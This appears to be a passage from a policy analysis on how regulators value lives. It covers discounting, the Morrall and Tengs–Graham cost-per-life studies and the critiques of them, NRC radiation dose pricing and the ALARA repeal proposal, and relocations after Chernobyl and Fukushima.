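Kaplow noted that scholars who oppose discounting people's wellbeing most often say it violates equal treatment. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* applied the point to regulation, arguing that a choice between preventing a car death and preventing a cancer death shouldn't depend on the current rate of return on investments. This seems right when the future victims are different people from those at risk today, perhaps not yet born, and would lose as many years of life.

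How to compare an accident now with a cancer later is less clear when the same person faces both risks. By OMB's figures, a 40-year-old can expect about 39 more years of life. An accident now would take all 39, while a cancer that killed her at 65 would take perhaps 15 or 20. Analysts can account for that difference by measuring cost per life-year saved, without deciding that the future matters less. OMB counted life-years but also discounted future ones. At its usual rate of 7 percent, a 40-year-old's 39 remaining years counted as 13.3, and a three-year-old's 75 remaining years counted as 14.3. This made the child's life worth only 8 percent more than the 40-year-old's, which few parents would accept.

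In *The Temporal Dimension in Environmental Law* (2001), Heinzerling challenged the assumption that a rule's benefit arrives late. She argued that a rule reduces risk from the day it takes effect, and that a cancer may begin long before a doctor can detect it, by which time it is too late to prevent. She also described the harm done by waiting to see whether the disease appears. A person who has breathed a carcinogen may wonder for decades whether she is safe, while someone who narrowly escapes a train knows at once. Interviews with people who lived near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant after its 1979 accident found a widespread fear that radiation had got into their bodies, genes and gardens.

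Heinzerling is right about when the government has to act and that dread is a harm. But counting the benefit as arriving today doesn't determine its size. A worker could reasonably pay less today to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in 30 years than to avoid the same chance of dying this year, because the later death would take fewer years from him. He could also pay more, if he fears a slow cancer more than a fall. People's actual choices could show which of these is more common, but whether the government should follow those choices is a value judgment.

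Donohue argues that a discount rate of 10 percent is too high and a rate of zero is wrong, which is the most plausible position for risks to people now alive. But even at a moderate rate of 3 percent, between six and ten of Morrall's final rules cost more than $5 million per life saved, depending on the delay.

### Scorecards and missing benefits

The other half of Heinzerling's complaint, about lowered risk estimates, is a question of fact. The law professor Richard Parker pressed it hardest in *Grading the Government*. He examined three "regulatory scorecards": Morrall's table, a tally of major rules by the economist Robert Hahn, and a study co-authored by John Graham that blamed irrational regulation for 60,000 deaths a year. Parker charged that all three used undisclosed data, biased samples and calculations that nobody could repeat, and presented guesses made before the rules took effect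 as measurements.

The last charge is unfair to Morrall, who states plainly in his article that his figures are not the actual costs and benefits of rules in action, though it is fairer to many of the people who quoted him. The charge about undisclosed data is harder to answer. In a summary for the Center for American Progress, Parker wrote that Morrall had revised agency estimates, sometimes by orders of magnitude and almost always in ways that made the rule look worse, without naming the studies that justified the changes. Morrall explains the change for ethylene oxide but doesn't identify his sources for the other 11 cases where he used a published study. An estimate from human data may well be better than one from rats, but readers can't judge whether his is better without knowing which study he used.

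Scorecards also tend to omit unquantified benefits. Parker found that Hahn's spreadsheet listed zero benefits for 41 of 136 major rules, including one to protect 3.9 million farm workers from acute pesticide poisoning. In later comments to the government, Parker added that for some rules, analysts had put a money value only on what agency staff considered side benefits, and not on the main ones. The same problem may affect Morrall's most extreme figure. Formaldehyde causes few deaths but many painful illnesses, according to Synapse Energy's *A History of Opposition to Federal Regulation*, so cost per life saved is a poor measure of a formaldehyde rule unless the illnesses are counted too.

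Official analyses can create such gaps on a much larger scale. In January 2026, EPA stopped estimating the dollar value of lives saved when it sets limits on fine particles and another widespread air pollutant, according to a New York Times report quoted in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026). Anyone who copied EPA's dollar figures for such a rule into a scorecard would leave out the rule's main benefit.

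In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) replied that most of the specific criticisms of his article rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He extended the list to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001 and again found wide differences in cost per life. Cancer rules were still less cost-effective than safety rules. They were also less cost-effective than rules that reduce heart disease, which suggests that the divide isn't simply between accidents and illnesses.

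### How much of the range survives

Morrall's best-known claim about the rules in force is that their costs per life saved differed nearly a thousandfold. He compared the arsenic rule, at $92.5 million, with the steering column rule, at $100,000, and left out the DES ban and all proposed and rejected rules. Without discounting, the arsenic rule would cost about 137 times as much per life saved as the steering column rule if its benefits came after 20 years, or 53 times as much if they came after 30.

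The rest of that gap would disappear only if Morrall had understated the lives saved by the arsenic rule at least 50-fold. An error that large is possible for a single rule if he did revise some estimates by orders of magnitude. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, especially since he also reduced the estimated benefits of safety rules, and undoing those reductions would make the cheap rules even cheaper per life saved. The thousandfold figure depends heavily on his discount rate and shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but some rules in force would probably still differ by a factor of ten or more after every reasonable correction.

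OMB's later figures fit this. OMB ranked ten rules from 1995 to 2000, which it had not chosen at random. This time it ranked them by cost per life-year, mostly using the agencies' own estimates. Two paid for themselves. Among the others with a reasonably definite figure, the cost per life-year ranged from about $50,000 for a car rule on head injuries to $1.16 million, about 23 times as much, for an OSHA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent.

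It also included ranges where the agencies gave them, and some were enormous. An EPA rule on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water might save 5,130 life-years a year or none, so its cost per life-year ranged from less than zero to infinity. For a rule like that, the uncertainty about its cost per life-year is larger than most of the differences between rules in the ranking.

These figures are averages over whole rules, so none of them directly measures spending on the last part of a risk. Morrall illustrated this with OSHA's proposal on grain dust, which can explode. Its average cost was a moderate $2.8 million per life, but most of the lives would be saved at large export elevators, while most of the cost would fall on small country ones. A high average cost also doesn't mean that the danger was trivial. The arsenic rule had the second-highest average cost of any final rule, yet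 it dealt with the highest individual risk of any of them, about 1.8 deaths a year per 1,000 workers exposed.

One pair of rows in Morrall's table may show the cost of removing the last part of a risk. Acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, appears twice under OSHA in 1978, with the same initial risk. The final rule would prevent 6.9 deaths a year at $37.6 million each, and the rejected one would prevent 0.6 a year at $308 million each. The table doesn't explain how the two are related, but the rejected entry looks like the extra step to a stricter limit. If so, OSHA accepted a high cost per life but rejected a further step that would have cost eight times as much per life. EPA seems to have behaved similarly. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save* analyzed the agency's past decisions and found that, other things being equal, it was more likely to choose a standard that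 cost less or saved more lives.

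## Could moving the money save 60,000 more lives a year?

Morrall compared government rules with one another, while a larger project at Harvard compared them with almost anything that might prevent an early death, from vaccinations to airplane safety. Tammy Tengs led the work as a graduate student under John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis before he ran OIRA. Tengs, Adams and colleagues collected published economic analyses of 587 measures in medicine, fatal injury prevention and toxin control for *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995).

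Those analyses had used different methods, so the team set common definitions and revised the published figures to fit them where it could. It then calculated each measure's net cost per life-year saved, discounting future life-years at 5 percent a year. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control. The median for toxin control was 58 times that for injury prevention, close to the gap Morrall found between cancer rules and safety rules.

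More than a thousand academic works have cited Tengs and colleagues, often for these medians. But a median gives every analysis the same weight, whether or not the measure was adopted. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the ten most expensive measures. Nine were toxin controls, and no agency had put any of them into force. EPA had never proposed the most expensive one, a limit on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year.

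### How the reallocation works

The 60,000 figure comes from a follow-up study by Tengs and Graham, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996). They kept the 185 measures that had national figures for cost and effect. They also asked experts what share of each measure's intended recipients were getting it in 1992.

Multiplying that share by the cost of full coverage gives current spending. In *Dying Too Soon*, a 1997 report for the think tank NCPA, Tengs gave the example of screening black newborns for sickle cell anemia. Screening and treating all of them would cost $226,876 a year. Since 80 percent were covered, she put current spending at $181,501.

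Suppose measure i would cost cᵢ and save eᵢ life-years at full coverage, and its current coverage is pᵢ. The country spends Σpᵢcᵢ and saves Σpᵢeᵢ life-years. The reallocation keeps total spending fixed but changes the coverage levels to save as many life-years as possible. An analyst ranks the measures by cost per life-year, funds the cheapest one fully, and moves down the list until the money runs out.

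Tengs demonstrated this with ten measures that together cost about $210 million a year and saved 7,645 life-years. When the same money went first to the measures with the lowest cost per life-year, it saved 9,325 life-years. It saved 8,999 when it went first to the measures that reached the most people, and 8,367 when it went first to those with the smallest total cost.

She estimated that all 185 measures together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. The best use of the same money would have saved about 1.23 million. In the 1996 study, the estimated gain was 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives as before for $31.1 billion a year less.

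That saving is larger than the $21.4 billion the whole set cost, which is possible only because some measures save more money than they cost. Advising pregnant women to stop smoking, for example, saves more on treatment for mothers and babies than it costs in doctors' time. Yet the experts thought only 80 percent of pregnant smokers got the advice.

### From missed opportunities to "statistical murder"

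The phrase "statistical murder" was Graham's, and Heinzerling traced it to his written testimony to Congress in early 1995. The record of those hearings, the House Committee on Science's *Risk Assessment and Cost Benefit Analysis* (1995), lists him as a witness on a bill that would have required risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses for federal health, safety and environmental rules.

Graham (1999), in *Testimony of John D. Graham*, told a Senate committee that moving "lifesaving resources" to cost-effective programmes could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost to taxpayers or the private sector. In the next sentence he said that "a smarter regulatory system" could give people more protection for less money. A listener would naturally conclude that bad regulation was costing 60,000 lives a year. The Heritage Foundation's *Making Regulatory Reform a Reality* made the same connection,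 citing the 60,000 lives just after it blamed risk regulation for most of the nation's $600 billion in annual regulatory costs.

When President George W. Bush nominated Graham to run OIRA in 2001, *Don't Put the Fox in Charge of the Hens*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, called the claim about regulation a myth. In the debate over the nomination (Congressional Record, *Nomination of John D. Graham*, 2001), Senator Fred Thompson said that Graham wanted smarter regulation, "not necessarily less", and that his center had found several rules cost-effective, including the one requiring lead-free gasoline. That is a reasonable defence of Graham's general outlook, but it doesn't justify his use of the number.

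Tengs disowned the claim when she told the Senate about the two studies, "We did not conduct an analysis of the output of the regulatory system". But she had done a similar analysis in her 1997 report, where she repeated the reallocation for 139 government regulations alone. She estimated that the regulations cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years, and that the best use of that money would have saved 211,000.

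The extra 117,000 life-years are about 18 percent of the gain from the full set. If the same proportion holds for deaths, better choices among regulations would save about 11,000 lives a year, not 60,200. By Tengs's figures, regulation was also much more cost-effective than one would expect from the toxin-control median. The regulations cost about $44,000 per life-year on average, while the other measures cost about $35,000.

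### Money that nobody was spending

Reallocation can move only money that somebody is already spending. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and Heinzerling found that EPA had carried out only 11 of those. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on asbestos products. EPA never imposed ten of those bans, and a federal appeals court threw out the other 21 in 1991.

Tengs told the Senate that the study had assumed only 20 of the 185 measures were not implemented at all. Even if all 20 were environmental, she and Graham must have treated at least 59 rules that were never in force as at least partly implemented. In 1997, her NCPA report still described a ban on asbestos in brake blocks as "current practice".

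Suppose a rule would cost $100 million a year and save one life-year, but no firm is following it. If the analyst records it as fully in force, the reallocation appears to free $100 million, enough to buy 1,000 life-years elsewhere at $100,000 each. It would not actually buy any, because nobody was spending the money. The same error can also make the possible gains look too small. The brake-block ban would have cost only about $29,000 per life-year, so recording it as in force hides a fairly cheap way to save lives.

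Heinzerling couldn't calculate how much this mattered, because Tengs and Graham hadn't published their coverage estimates and didn't answer her requests for them. Tengs's figures suggest that it had little effect on the total. The reallocation funds the cheapest life-years first, so any imaginary money pays for the last measures on the list, which cost about $600,000 per life-year. At that price, $1 billion of imaginary spending adds only about 1,700 life-years to a gain of roughly 636,000. A larger sum would also fund somewhat cheaper measures, but spending on all 139 regulations totaled only $4.11 billion. The error weakens the case against regulators more, because that case includes waste that never happened.

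Some measures also appeared on the list more than once. Controls on arsenic from copper smelters appeared three times, and controls on arsenic from glass plants twice. The 1995 study gave two estimates for the glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. If the reallocation treated these as separate measures, it could have cancelled the expensive one, funded the cheap one and recorded a gain, even though both estimates were for the same controls at the same factories. Heinzerling couldn't tell whether this had happened.

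Her most damaging evidence came from the appendices to Tengs's dissertation, which broke down the gain of 60,200 lives by source. More than half of it came from medicine and about 5 percent from toxin control. Less than 2 percent, or at most about 1,200 lives, came from moving money among measures under EPA's authority. Apart from encouraging people to reduce radon in their homes, the cost-effective toxin controls that nobody had adopted would have saved 24 lives.

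Graham could answer that the 2 percent leaves out the gains from moving money out of EPA's field and into medicine. If EPA's whole field is a poor place to spend money, those gains will be large, and moving money around within the field won't help much. That is a fair reply if the money can be moved from one field to the other.

### Tengs and Heinzerling answer each other

Tengs defended the research in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), and Heinzerling addressed her points one by one in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* (2002).

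Tengs defended including measures that nobody had adopted, and she was right to, since a study of missed opportunities needs them. Heinzerling agreed, but objected to counting money as spent when it wasn't. Tengs answered that the experts she had consulted believed some firms were taking these steps voluntarily. She didn't say which steps or how many firms, and Heinzerling doubted that a company would volunteer for controls costing millions of dollars per life saved.

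Asbestos may be a partial exception, because American manufacturers had already given up much of it by 1992, partly for fear of lawsuits. But if a firm dropped asbestos to avoid being sued, its spending wasn't due to an EPA rule, and EPA couldn't redirect that money by changing its priorities.

Tengs wrote that there was no way of knowing whether the sample was representative. Heinzerling replied that it was possible to know for the 90 environmental measures. Fifty of them fell under a section of the Clean Air Act that Congress had rewritten in 1990, and 31 belonged to the failed asbestos ban, so 81 came from legal provisions that were no longer in use. Her answer is convincing. Even if Tengs were right, that uncertainty would be a reason not to generalize from these measures to environmental regulation as a whole.

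Heinzerling had also asked why the study moved money only among programmes that save lives, and left out military spending, farm subsidies and leaf blowers. Tengs replied that the narrower scope made scientific sense. Her position was the stronger one here, because whether a hospital spends its money badly doesn't depend on what the country spends on the military.

Tengs and Heinzerling came closer to agreement on benefits that the study left out. Tengs pointed out that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, so the omission needn't be biased against environmental rules. Heinzerling agreed that those measures have uncounted benefits but rejected the conclusion, because pollution controls usually protect wildlife as well as people, while motorcycle helmet laws protect only people. She had noted earlier that cancer is often the only deadly effect of a toxin that analysts can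 quantify. The omission probably does understate the benefits of toxin control more than those of other measures, though neither of them could say by how much.

Tengs argued that measuring benefits in life-years doesn't discriminate against old people, because five extra years count the same for anyone. Heinzerling answered that the people who can gain only five years are mostly old or sick, so a programme that protects them will always rank lower. Both statements are true. Whether the lower ranking is unfair depends on whether public policy should save as many years as possible or protect each person's life equally. Tengs and Heinzerling also repeated the dispute over discounting, without settling it.

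Tengs's only reply to the charge that Graham had misused the research was that the Senate had considered the matter at his hearings. Heinzerling pointed out that 37 senators had then voted against him. Neither reply shows that the 60,200 figure measures regulatory failure.

### Why the savings would not reach a clinic

The study's evidence of neglect in medicine and injury prevention is much stronger than its evidence against regulators. The coverage figures are expert estimates, so the exact total is not very reliable, but some of the individual gaps are striking. Sickle cell screening cost $236 per life-year saved, and a fifth of black newborns weren't getting it. OSHA had considered a standard for safer work practices in electric power generation, at $59,000 per life-year, but hadn't adopted it. That was a regulatory failure, but fixing it would require adding a rule.

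Tengs proposed taking $45,000 a year from emission controls at phosphorus plants and using it to screen the remaining newborns, who would gain 192 life-years. This is a very effective comparison of prices, but as a plan it has the same problem as the Kingston cleanup, because the money belongs to the companies that own the plants.

If EPA relaxed the rule, the owners might keep the $45,000, lower their prices or raise wages. If they kept all of it as taxable profit, the Treasury would collect $15,750 at the top federal corporate rate of the time, 35 percent. That money would go into general revenue, and legislators would still have to decide to spend it on screening. Similarly, a vaccination programme's budget grows when a government or an insurer adds money to it, and a factory's lower costs don't oblige anyone to do that.

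Tengs notes in her report that she took a "societal" perspective and didn't distinguish public spending from private. This is a reasonable way to count the resources a safety measure uses, since a dollar's worth of steel or labor is used up whoever pays for it. But it can't show that anyone has the power to move the money from one safety measure to another.

Transfers are much easier when one body pays for both things. The complaint in the Heritage Foundation speech, that money spent on negligible risks can't pay for police or schools, is true of a town that has to pay for its own water treatment. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) faces a similar tradeoff when it decides which treatments the public health service should buy. According to *The inaugural HEMA report*, a 2026 article on how to value treatments, NICE assumes that health spending is fixed, so money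 for a new treatment has to come from other useful care. The United States has no national body with that authority.

American health spending can still cause deaths elsewhere, but less directly. Vanness, Lomas and Ahn (2020), in *A Health Opportunity Cost Threshold for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in the United States*, simulated what happens when higher spending raises insurance premiums. Some people drop their insurance, and some of them then fall ill or die. Relaxing an expensive pollution rule might help people in a similar way if it lowered prices and left households with more money. But households would spend most of that money on things other than health care, so it is unlikely to buy life-years at the $236 that Tengs calculated for screening.

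EPA can make one kind of transfer itself, by replacing an expensive requirement on a refinery with a cheaper, more useful one. But in the Harvard data, transfers within EPA's authority produced less than 2 percent of the gain. Most of the rest depended on doctors, hospitals, insurers and legislators, who could act without EPA repealing anything. For example, a state could have paid its share of the $45,000 to screen its remaining newborns even if phosphorus plants kept their filters.

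## What has been spent to avoid small radiation doses?

Morrall and Tengs had to calculate what each measure cost per life or life-year saved. For radiation, the NRC, which licenses reactors as well as hospitals and laboratories that use radioactive material, publishes the dollar value its analysts are to place on a reduction in dose. Anyone who knows what a measure costs and how much dose it prevents can therefore check whether it costs more than the NRC says that reduction is worth.

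The price of avoiding a radiation dose is given per person-rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for how much harm each kind of radiation does to the body. One person-rem is 1 rem received by one person, or 0.1 rem received by each of ten people. The average American receives about 0.62 rem a year from sources such as minerals in the ground and medical X-rays, according to figures in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff.

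Adding up doses this way assumes the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Data on atomic bomb survivors fit a straight line down to about 10 rem. In a rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC explained that any effect below that dose can't be distinguished from ordinary cancers. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, or roughly 20,000 in a group of 100,000. If everyone in that group received 1 rem, the model would predict about 58 extra cancer deaths, too few for any study to detect reliably.

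Under a model with no safe dose, a regulator has no obvious point at which to stop reducing exposure. The duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) was meant to provide one. NRC licensees must make every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the legal limits as is practical, considering the available technology and the costs and benefits of improvements. ALARA therefore requires the weighing of costs against benefits that the Delaney clause forbids.

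### What a person-rem is worth

NRC staff explained the agency's current price for avoiding one person-rem in a 2022 report, *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*. The NRC multiplies the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the risk of a fatal cancer per person-rem. Its VSL is $9.0 million in 2014 dollars, the average of the figures that EPA and the Department of Transportation then used. EPA estimates that each person-rem causes 0.00058 cancer deaths, or about one death for every 1,700 person-rem. Multiplying the two gives about $5,200 per person-rem.

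Dividing the price by the risk turns it back into a cost per death averted. This table uses EPA's risk estimate for all three of the prices the NRC has adopted:

| Year adopted | Price per person-rem | Where it came from | Implied cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | An interim choice; published values ran from $10 to $980 | $1.7 million |
| 1995 | $2,000 | A $3 million VSL times an older risk estimate, rounded | $3.4 million |
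| 2022 | $5,200 (2014 dollars) | A $9.0 million VSL times EPA's risk estimate | $9.0 million |

Adjusted for inflation, the price has risen much less than it appears to in the table. Because of inflation, the original $1,000 from 1975 had the buying power of about $4,400 in 2014. The $2,000 adopted in 1995 was worth less than the $1,000 had been in 1975. The NRC now adjusts the price every year for inflation and income growth. With the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, the same multiplication would give about $8,200.

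The risk estimate behind this arithmetic is uncertain. EPA's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.00028 to 0.001 deaths per person-rem, so a measure that costs $5,200 per person-rem could cost anywhere from $5.2 million to $19 million per death prevented. The interval also depends on the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose, and if very small doses do no harm, the money prevents no deaths.

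NRC staff treat the price of $5,200 per person-rem as a rough guide. When a measure's cost is within about a factor of five of breaking even, they typically rely more on other considerations. That range runs from about $1,000 to $26,000 per person-rem, or $1.8 million to $45 million per death avoided.

### What plants have paid

Only one NRC regulation puts a dollar value on radiation dose, and it still uses the 1975 figure. It covers the radioactive gas and liquid that reactors release in normal operation. Once a design meets certain low dose levels, the owner doesn't have to add equipment that would cost more than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevents among people within 50 miles. This figure is far too low by today's values, so the rule requires too little spending, whereas Breyer described regulators requiring too much.

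Raising the price per person-rem might not change much, though. The staff who handle these decisions said that it would have to rise at least tenfold before any past decision needed another look. A tenfold increase from $1,000 would be $10,000 per person-rem, or about $17 million per death averted. The equipment that plants left out would therefore have cost more than it was worth even at the current VSL.

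Many of the plant changes in the NRC's records were only studied. In 1985, analysts tested 80 possible improvements to General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor against the $1,000 price. After a court ruling in 1989, NRC staff examined design changes that might limit a severe accident at the Limerick, Comanche Peak and Watts Bar plants. After the Fukushima accident, they analyzed moving spent fuel out of storage pools sooner, using prices of $2,000 and $4,000. None of these studies is evidence that anyone spent the money, and counting the cost of the changes as spending would repeat the error Heinzerling found in the Harvard data.

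The evidence of high spending is better for work inside the plants. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC reported that licensees vary widely in what they will pay to reduce dose, and that their figures generally "significantly exceed" its own. But plants are paying partly to keep skilled workers available, since a worker who reaches the dose limit has to stop work. Suppose shielding costs $20,000 for each person-rem it prevents, or $34 million per death averted if only health is counted. If finding a replacement worker would cost the plant $15,000 for each rem, the shielding's net cost falls to $5,000 per person-rem, just under the NRC's figure. NRC staff accept this as a valid reason for a plant to pay more.

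The higher figures don't prove that plants are overspending on residual risk. The variation between plants is a stronger reason to suspect inefficient spending. If two plants with similar labor costs pay $5,000 and $50,000 for the same dose reduction, moving money from the second plant to the first would prevent more dose for the same total spending.

### Air standards and contaminated sites

EPA also limits radioactive pollution. Morrall's table includes some of its radionuclide rules, and his 10 percent discount rate raises their estimated cost, as it does for the other cancer rules in the table. The NRC's price allows a simpler check on a standard now in dispute.

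The NRC has proposed raising an annual limit on the dose from radioactive air pollution from 10 millirem (thousandths of a rem) to 25. Someone who received the whole extra 15 millirem would face an added risk of fatal cancer of about one in 115,000 for each year of exposure. At $5,200 per person-rem, avoiding that dose is worth $78 a year, so a filter that protected 100 such people would be worth up to $7,800 a year. The Environmental Protection Network objected that the NRC had estimated neither the savings nor the deaths from this change. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the stricter limit is worth keeping.

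Cleaning a former nuclear site down to natural background levels is the easiest practice to criticize. If leftover contamination gave ten future residents 1 millirem a year each, they would receive one person-rem in total over a century. Spending $1 million to remove that contamination would cost about $1.7 billion per death averted. The Environmental Protection Network, which wants to keep ALARA, agreed that clean-up shouldn't go unnecessarily far. It suggested explicit criteria for when to stop, and it wanted the decision to include the risks to clean-up workers and of transporting the waste.

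Clean-up after a major accident can be a much better use of money, because the doses are larger. *J-value assessment of remediation measures following the Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi* (2017) assessed measures that authorities had carried out, including soil treatment and urban decontamination, and found many of them highly cost-effective.

### Moving people away from Chernobyl and Fukushima

The same research programme reached a very different conclusion about moving people permanently. Its leader, Philip Thomas, is a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol. His J-value, or judgement value, compares the cost of a safety measure with the most that is worth spending for the life expectancy it adds. A J-value above 1 means the measure costs too much.

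*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to long-term or permanent relocation. For Chernobyl, it used data from a 1992 International Atomic Energy Agency and European Commission study of the response to the accident. Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people in 1986, and the J-value supported moving 26 to 62 percent of them. It supported moving none of the 220,000 people relocated after 1990, a conclusion the 1992 study had also reached on health grounds. By this measure, 9 to 22 percent of all 335,000 moves were justified. For Fukushima, the J-value did not support long-term relocation for any of the 160,000 people who left.

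Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson challenged the study, and *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2019) responds to their criticisms. The study's result depends heavily on the value assigned to a few months of life expectancy.

The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* reports that the method supports relocation when staying would shorten people's life expectancy by at least nine months. This figure is an average. If a fatal radiation cancer shortens its victim's life by 15 years, an average loss of nine months means one person in 20 dies of it. That is a very large risk by the standards of other regulation. In the Benzene case, Justice Stevens thought a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be significant.

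The later Chernobyl moves averted a loss of at most three months of life expectancy per person, according to South West Nuclear Hub's *J-Value Rating Service For Assessing Nuclear Safety Systems*. On the same assumption, that is equivalent to about one death for every 60 people. Preventing that loss would be worth up to $150,000 per person at the NRC's VSL, without discounting, which might have covered the cost of a move. But at that price, moving 220,000 people would cost $33 billion, and the Soviet Union and its successor states could have saved many more lives by spending that money in other ways. A poorer country has good reason to stop spending on a risk sooner, so the conclusion about these moves wouldn't automatically apply to a richer one.

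The case against the Fukushima relocation is stronger, despite Japan's wealth, because the doses were lower. The Hazards Forum, a British engineering safety group, reported that even in the worst-affected town, residents would have lost less life expectancy by staying than Londoners lose to air pollution.

Relocation also created a countervailing risk, because leaving killed people. The Hazards Forum put the deaths from physical and mental exhaustion among Fukushima evacuees at 1,121 in the first three years. It concluded that evacuees lost more life expectancy, on average, than they would have lost by staying.

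It would take about 1.9 million person-rem to cause 1,121 cancer deaths, by EPA's risk estimate. Spread over 160,000 people, that is 12 rem each, or almost 20 years of the average American's dose. Leaving caused more deaths than it prevented unless it spared people at least that dose on average.

That comparison counts every death equally. Exhaustion is most dangerous to people who are old or ill, so each of these deaths may have taken fewer years of life than a cancer death would. It is also hard to know whether a frail person who died after a move would have lived much longer at home. Even so, the deaths are a serious harm that planners would miss if they considered only radiation.

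The evidence against the initial emergency evacuation is much weaker. In March 2011 officials couldn't know how much radiation the damaged reactors would release, and the J-value study covered only long absences. The Hazards Forum's statement that nobody should have been evacuated because of radiation therefore goes further than the study. Leaving for a few weeks while the reactors are unstable may be sensible even if staying away for years is not. But according to the University of Bristol, about 85,000 of 111,000 people had still not gone home after four and a half years.

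### The move to abolish ALARA

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, and to consider fixed dose limits instead. The order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported. The Department of Energy acted before the NRC, dropping ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement and citing economic and operational burdens, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

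The NRC published its own proposal on July 15, 2026, and took comments until August 31. It plans to issue the final rule on February 17, 2027, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The proposal would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep the linear model, because the NRC found no alternative ready to use. It would also keep the main dose limits, including 5 rem a year for workers, but allow more exceptions to them. Below the limits, a "graded approach" would require licensees to take stricter precautions as doses pass set levels.

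The NRC argues that ALARA, in practice, no longer includes a test of reasonableness. Licensees can't tell when they have done enough, and inspectors may enforce the duty inconsistently, so plants reduce dose wherever they can without asking whether this is worth the cost. Breakthrough Institute's *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards* adds that radiation standards are built into plant design and raise running costs, which limits the benefits of nuclear power.

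The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* criticizes the NRC for reaffirming the science behind the linear model while abandoning the principle based on it. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* cites studies of radiation workers that support a linear link at low doses. These studies are a good reply to the view that small doses are harmless, but they don't answer the NRC's complaint about cost, since a real risk can still be too expensive to remove.

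The weakest part of the NRC's case is its estimate of the savings. The agency expects industry to save about $9.53 million a year and regulators about $950,000. The Environmental Protection Network divided the industry's share among more than 17,000 licensees and got about $560 each. The Network also found that the NRC's draft analysis had listed increased exposure of workers and the public as a benefit. The analysis described the health effects as "of unknown magnitude" but expected to be minimal.

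The NRC values avoided radiation exposure at $5,200 per person-rem. At that rate, about 2,000 extra person-rem a year would cancel the $10.5 million in annual savings that the NRC has counted for the rule. That is the total dose if 400 workers each received the full annual limit, and it corresponds to slightly more than one expected death.

They might not rise that much. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that he expected no major changes at existing large reactors (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, Associated Press). He expected the benefit to come from new, smaller reactors, whose designers could work faster with clearer requirements. Faster construction could easily be worth more than $10.5 million a year. But the Environmental Protection Network argued that the NRC had not identified any project that ALARA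 had delayed, so there is no more evidence for the largest possible benefit than for the largest possible cost.

The group also asked why the NRC couldn't keep ALARA and publish clear guidance on when to stop. The NRC had already concluded in its proposal that clarifying the principle alone would not produce a lasting solution. It could have taken the firmer step of updating the price that its rule on routine reactor releases has used as a stopping point since 1975, and telling every licensee that reductions costing more than that were not required.

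The graded approach uses dose levels instead. This is simpler for a small hospital, which doesn't have to calculate the cost of each person-rem it avoids. But it could let one licensee ignore a very cheap reduction because its doses were below the set level, and require another to take an expensive precaution because its doses were slightly above it.

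## Has ranking risks moved money to the larger ones?

The NRC can compare any two radiation hazards by dose. EPA has no common unit for radon in a basement, an oil spill and a hazy view, and until the mid-1980s it had never compared all its problems with one another. In 1986 its administrator, Lee Thomas, asked for such a comparison, and his staff produced *Unfinished Business* (1987). The report became the model for comparative risk assessment, which ranks different hazards by size so that effort can go to the largest.

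### How EPA ranked its problems

About 75 career managers and experts from all of EPA's programmes worked on the rankings for roughly nine months. They listed 31 environmental problems, mostly following the divisions in existing laws and programmes. Four groups then ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage and "welfare" losses such as haze and damaged materials, but nobody tried to combine the four lists.

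Morgenstern (1987), who directed the EPA office that produced the rankings, explained their limits in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*. The groups ranked problems only by residual risk, the risk that remained under existing controls. They did not consider how much it would cost to reduce a risk, whether people accepted it voluntarily, or whether EPA had legal authority over it. A problem could therefore rank low because EPA was already working hard to contain it, which Morgenstern thought was true of water pollution from factories and cities. Cutting that effort might bring the risk back, so the rankings could help identify where to spend more but not where to spend less.

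Cancer was the easiest kind of health risk to estimate. These rows combine some of the cancer group's results with Morgenstern's summary of EPA's effort and of national opinion polls, which asked about broader groups such as radiation and chemical waste disposal:

| Problem | Rank for cancer | Estimated cancers a year | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000 to 20,000 | Low | Low |
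| Workers' exposure to chemicals | 1 (tied) | 250 from four substances | Low | Medium |
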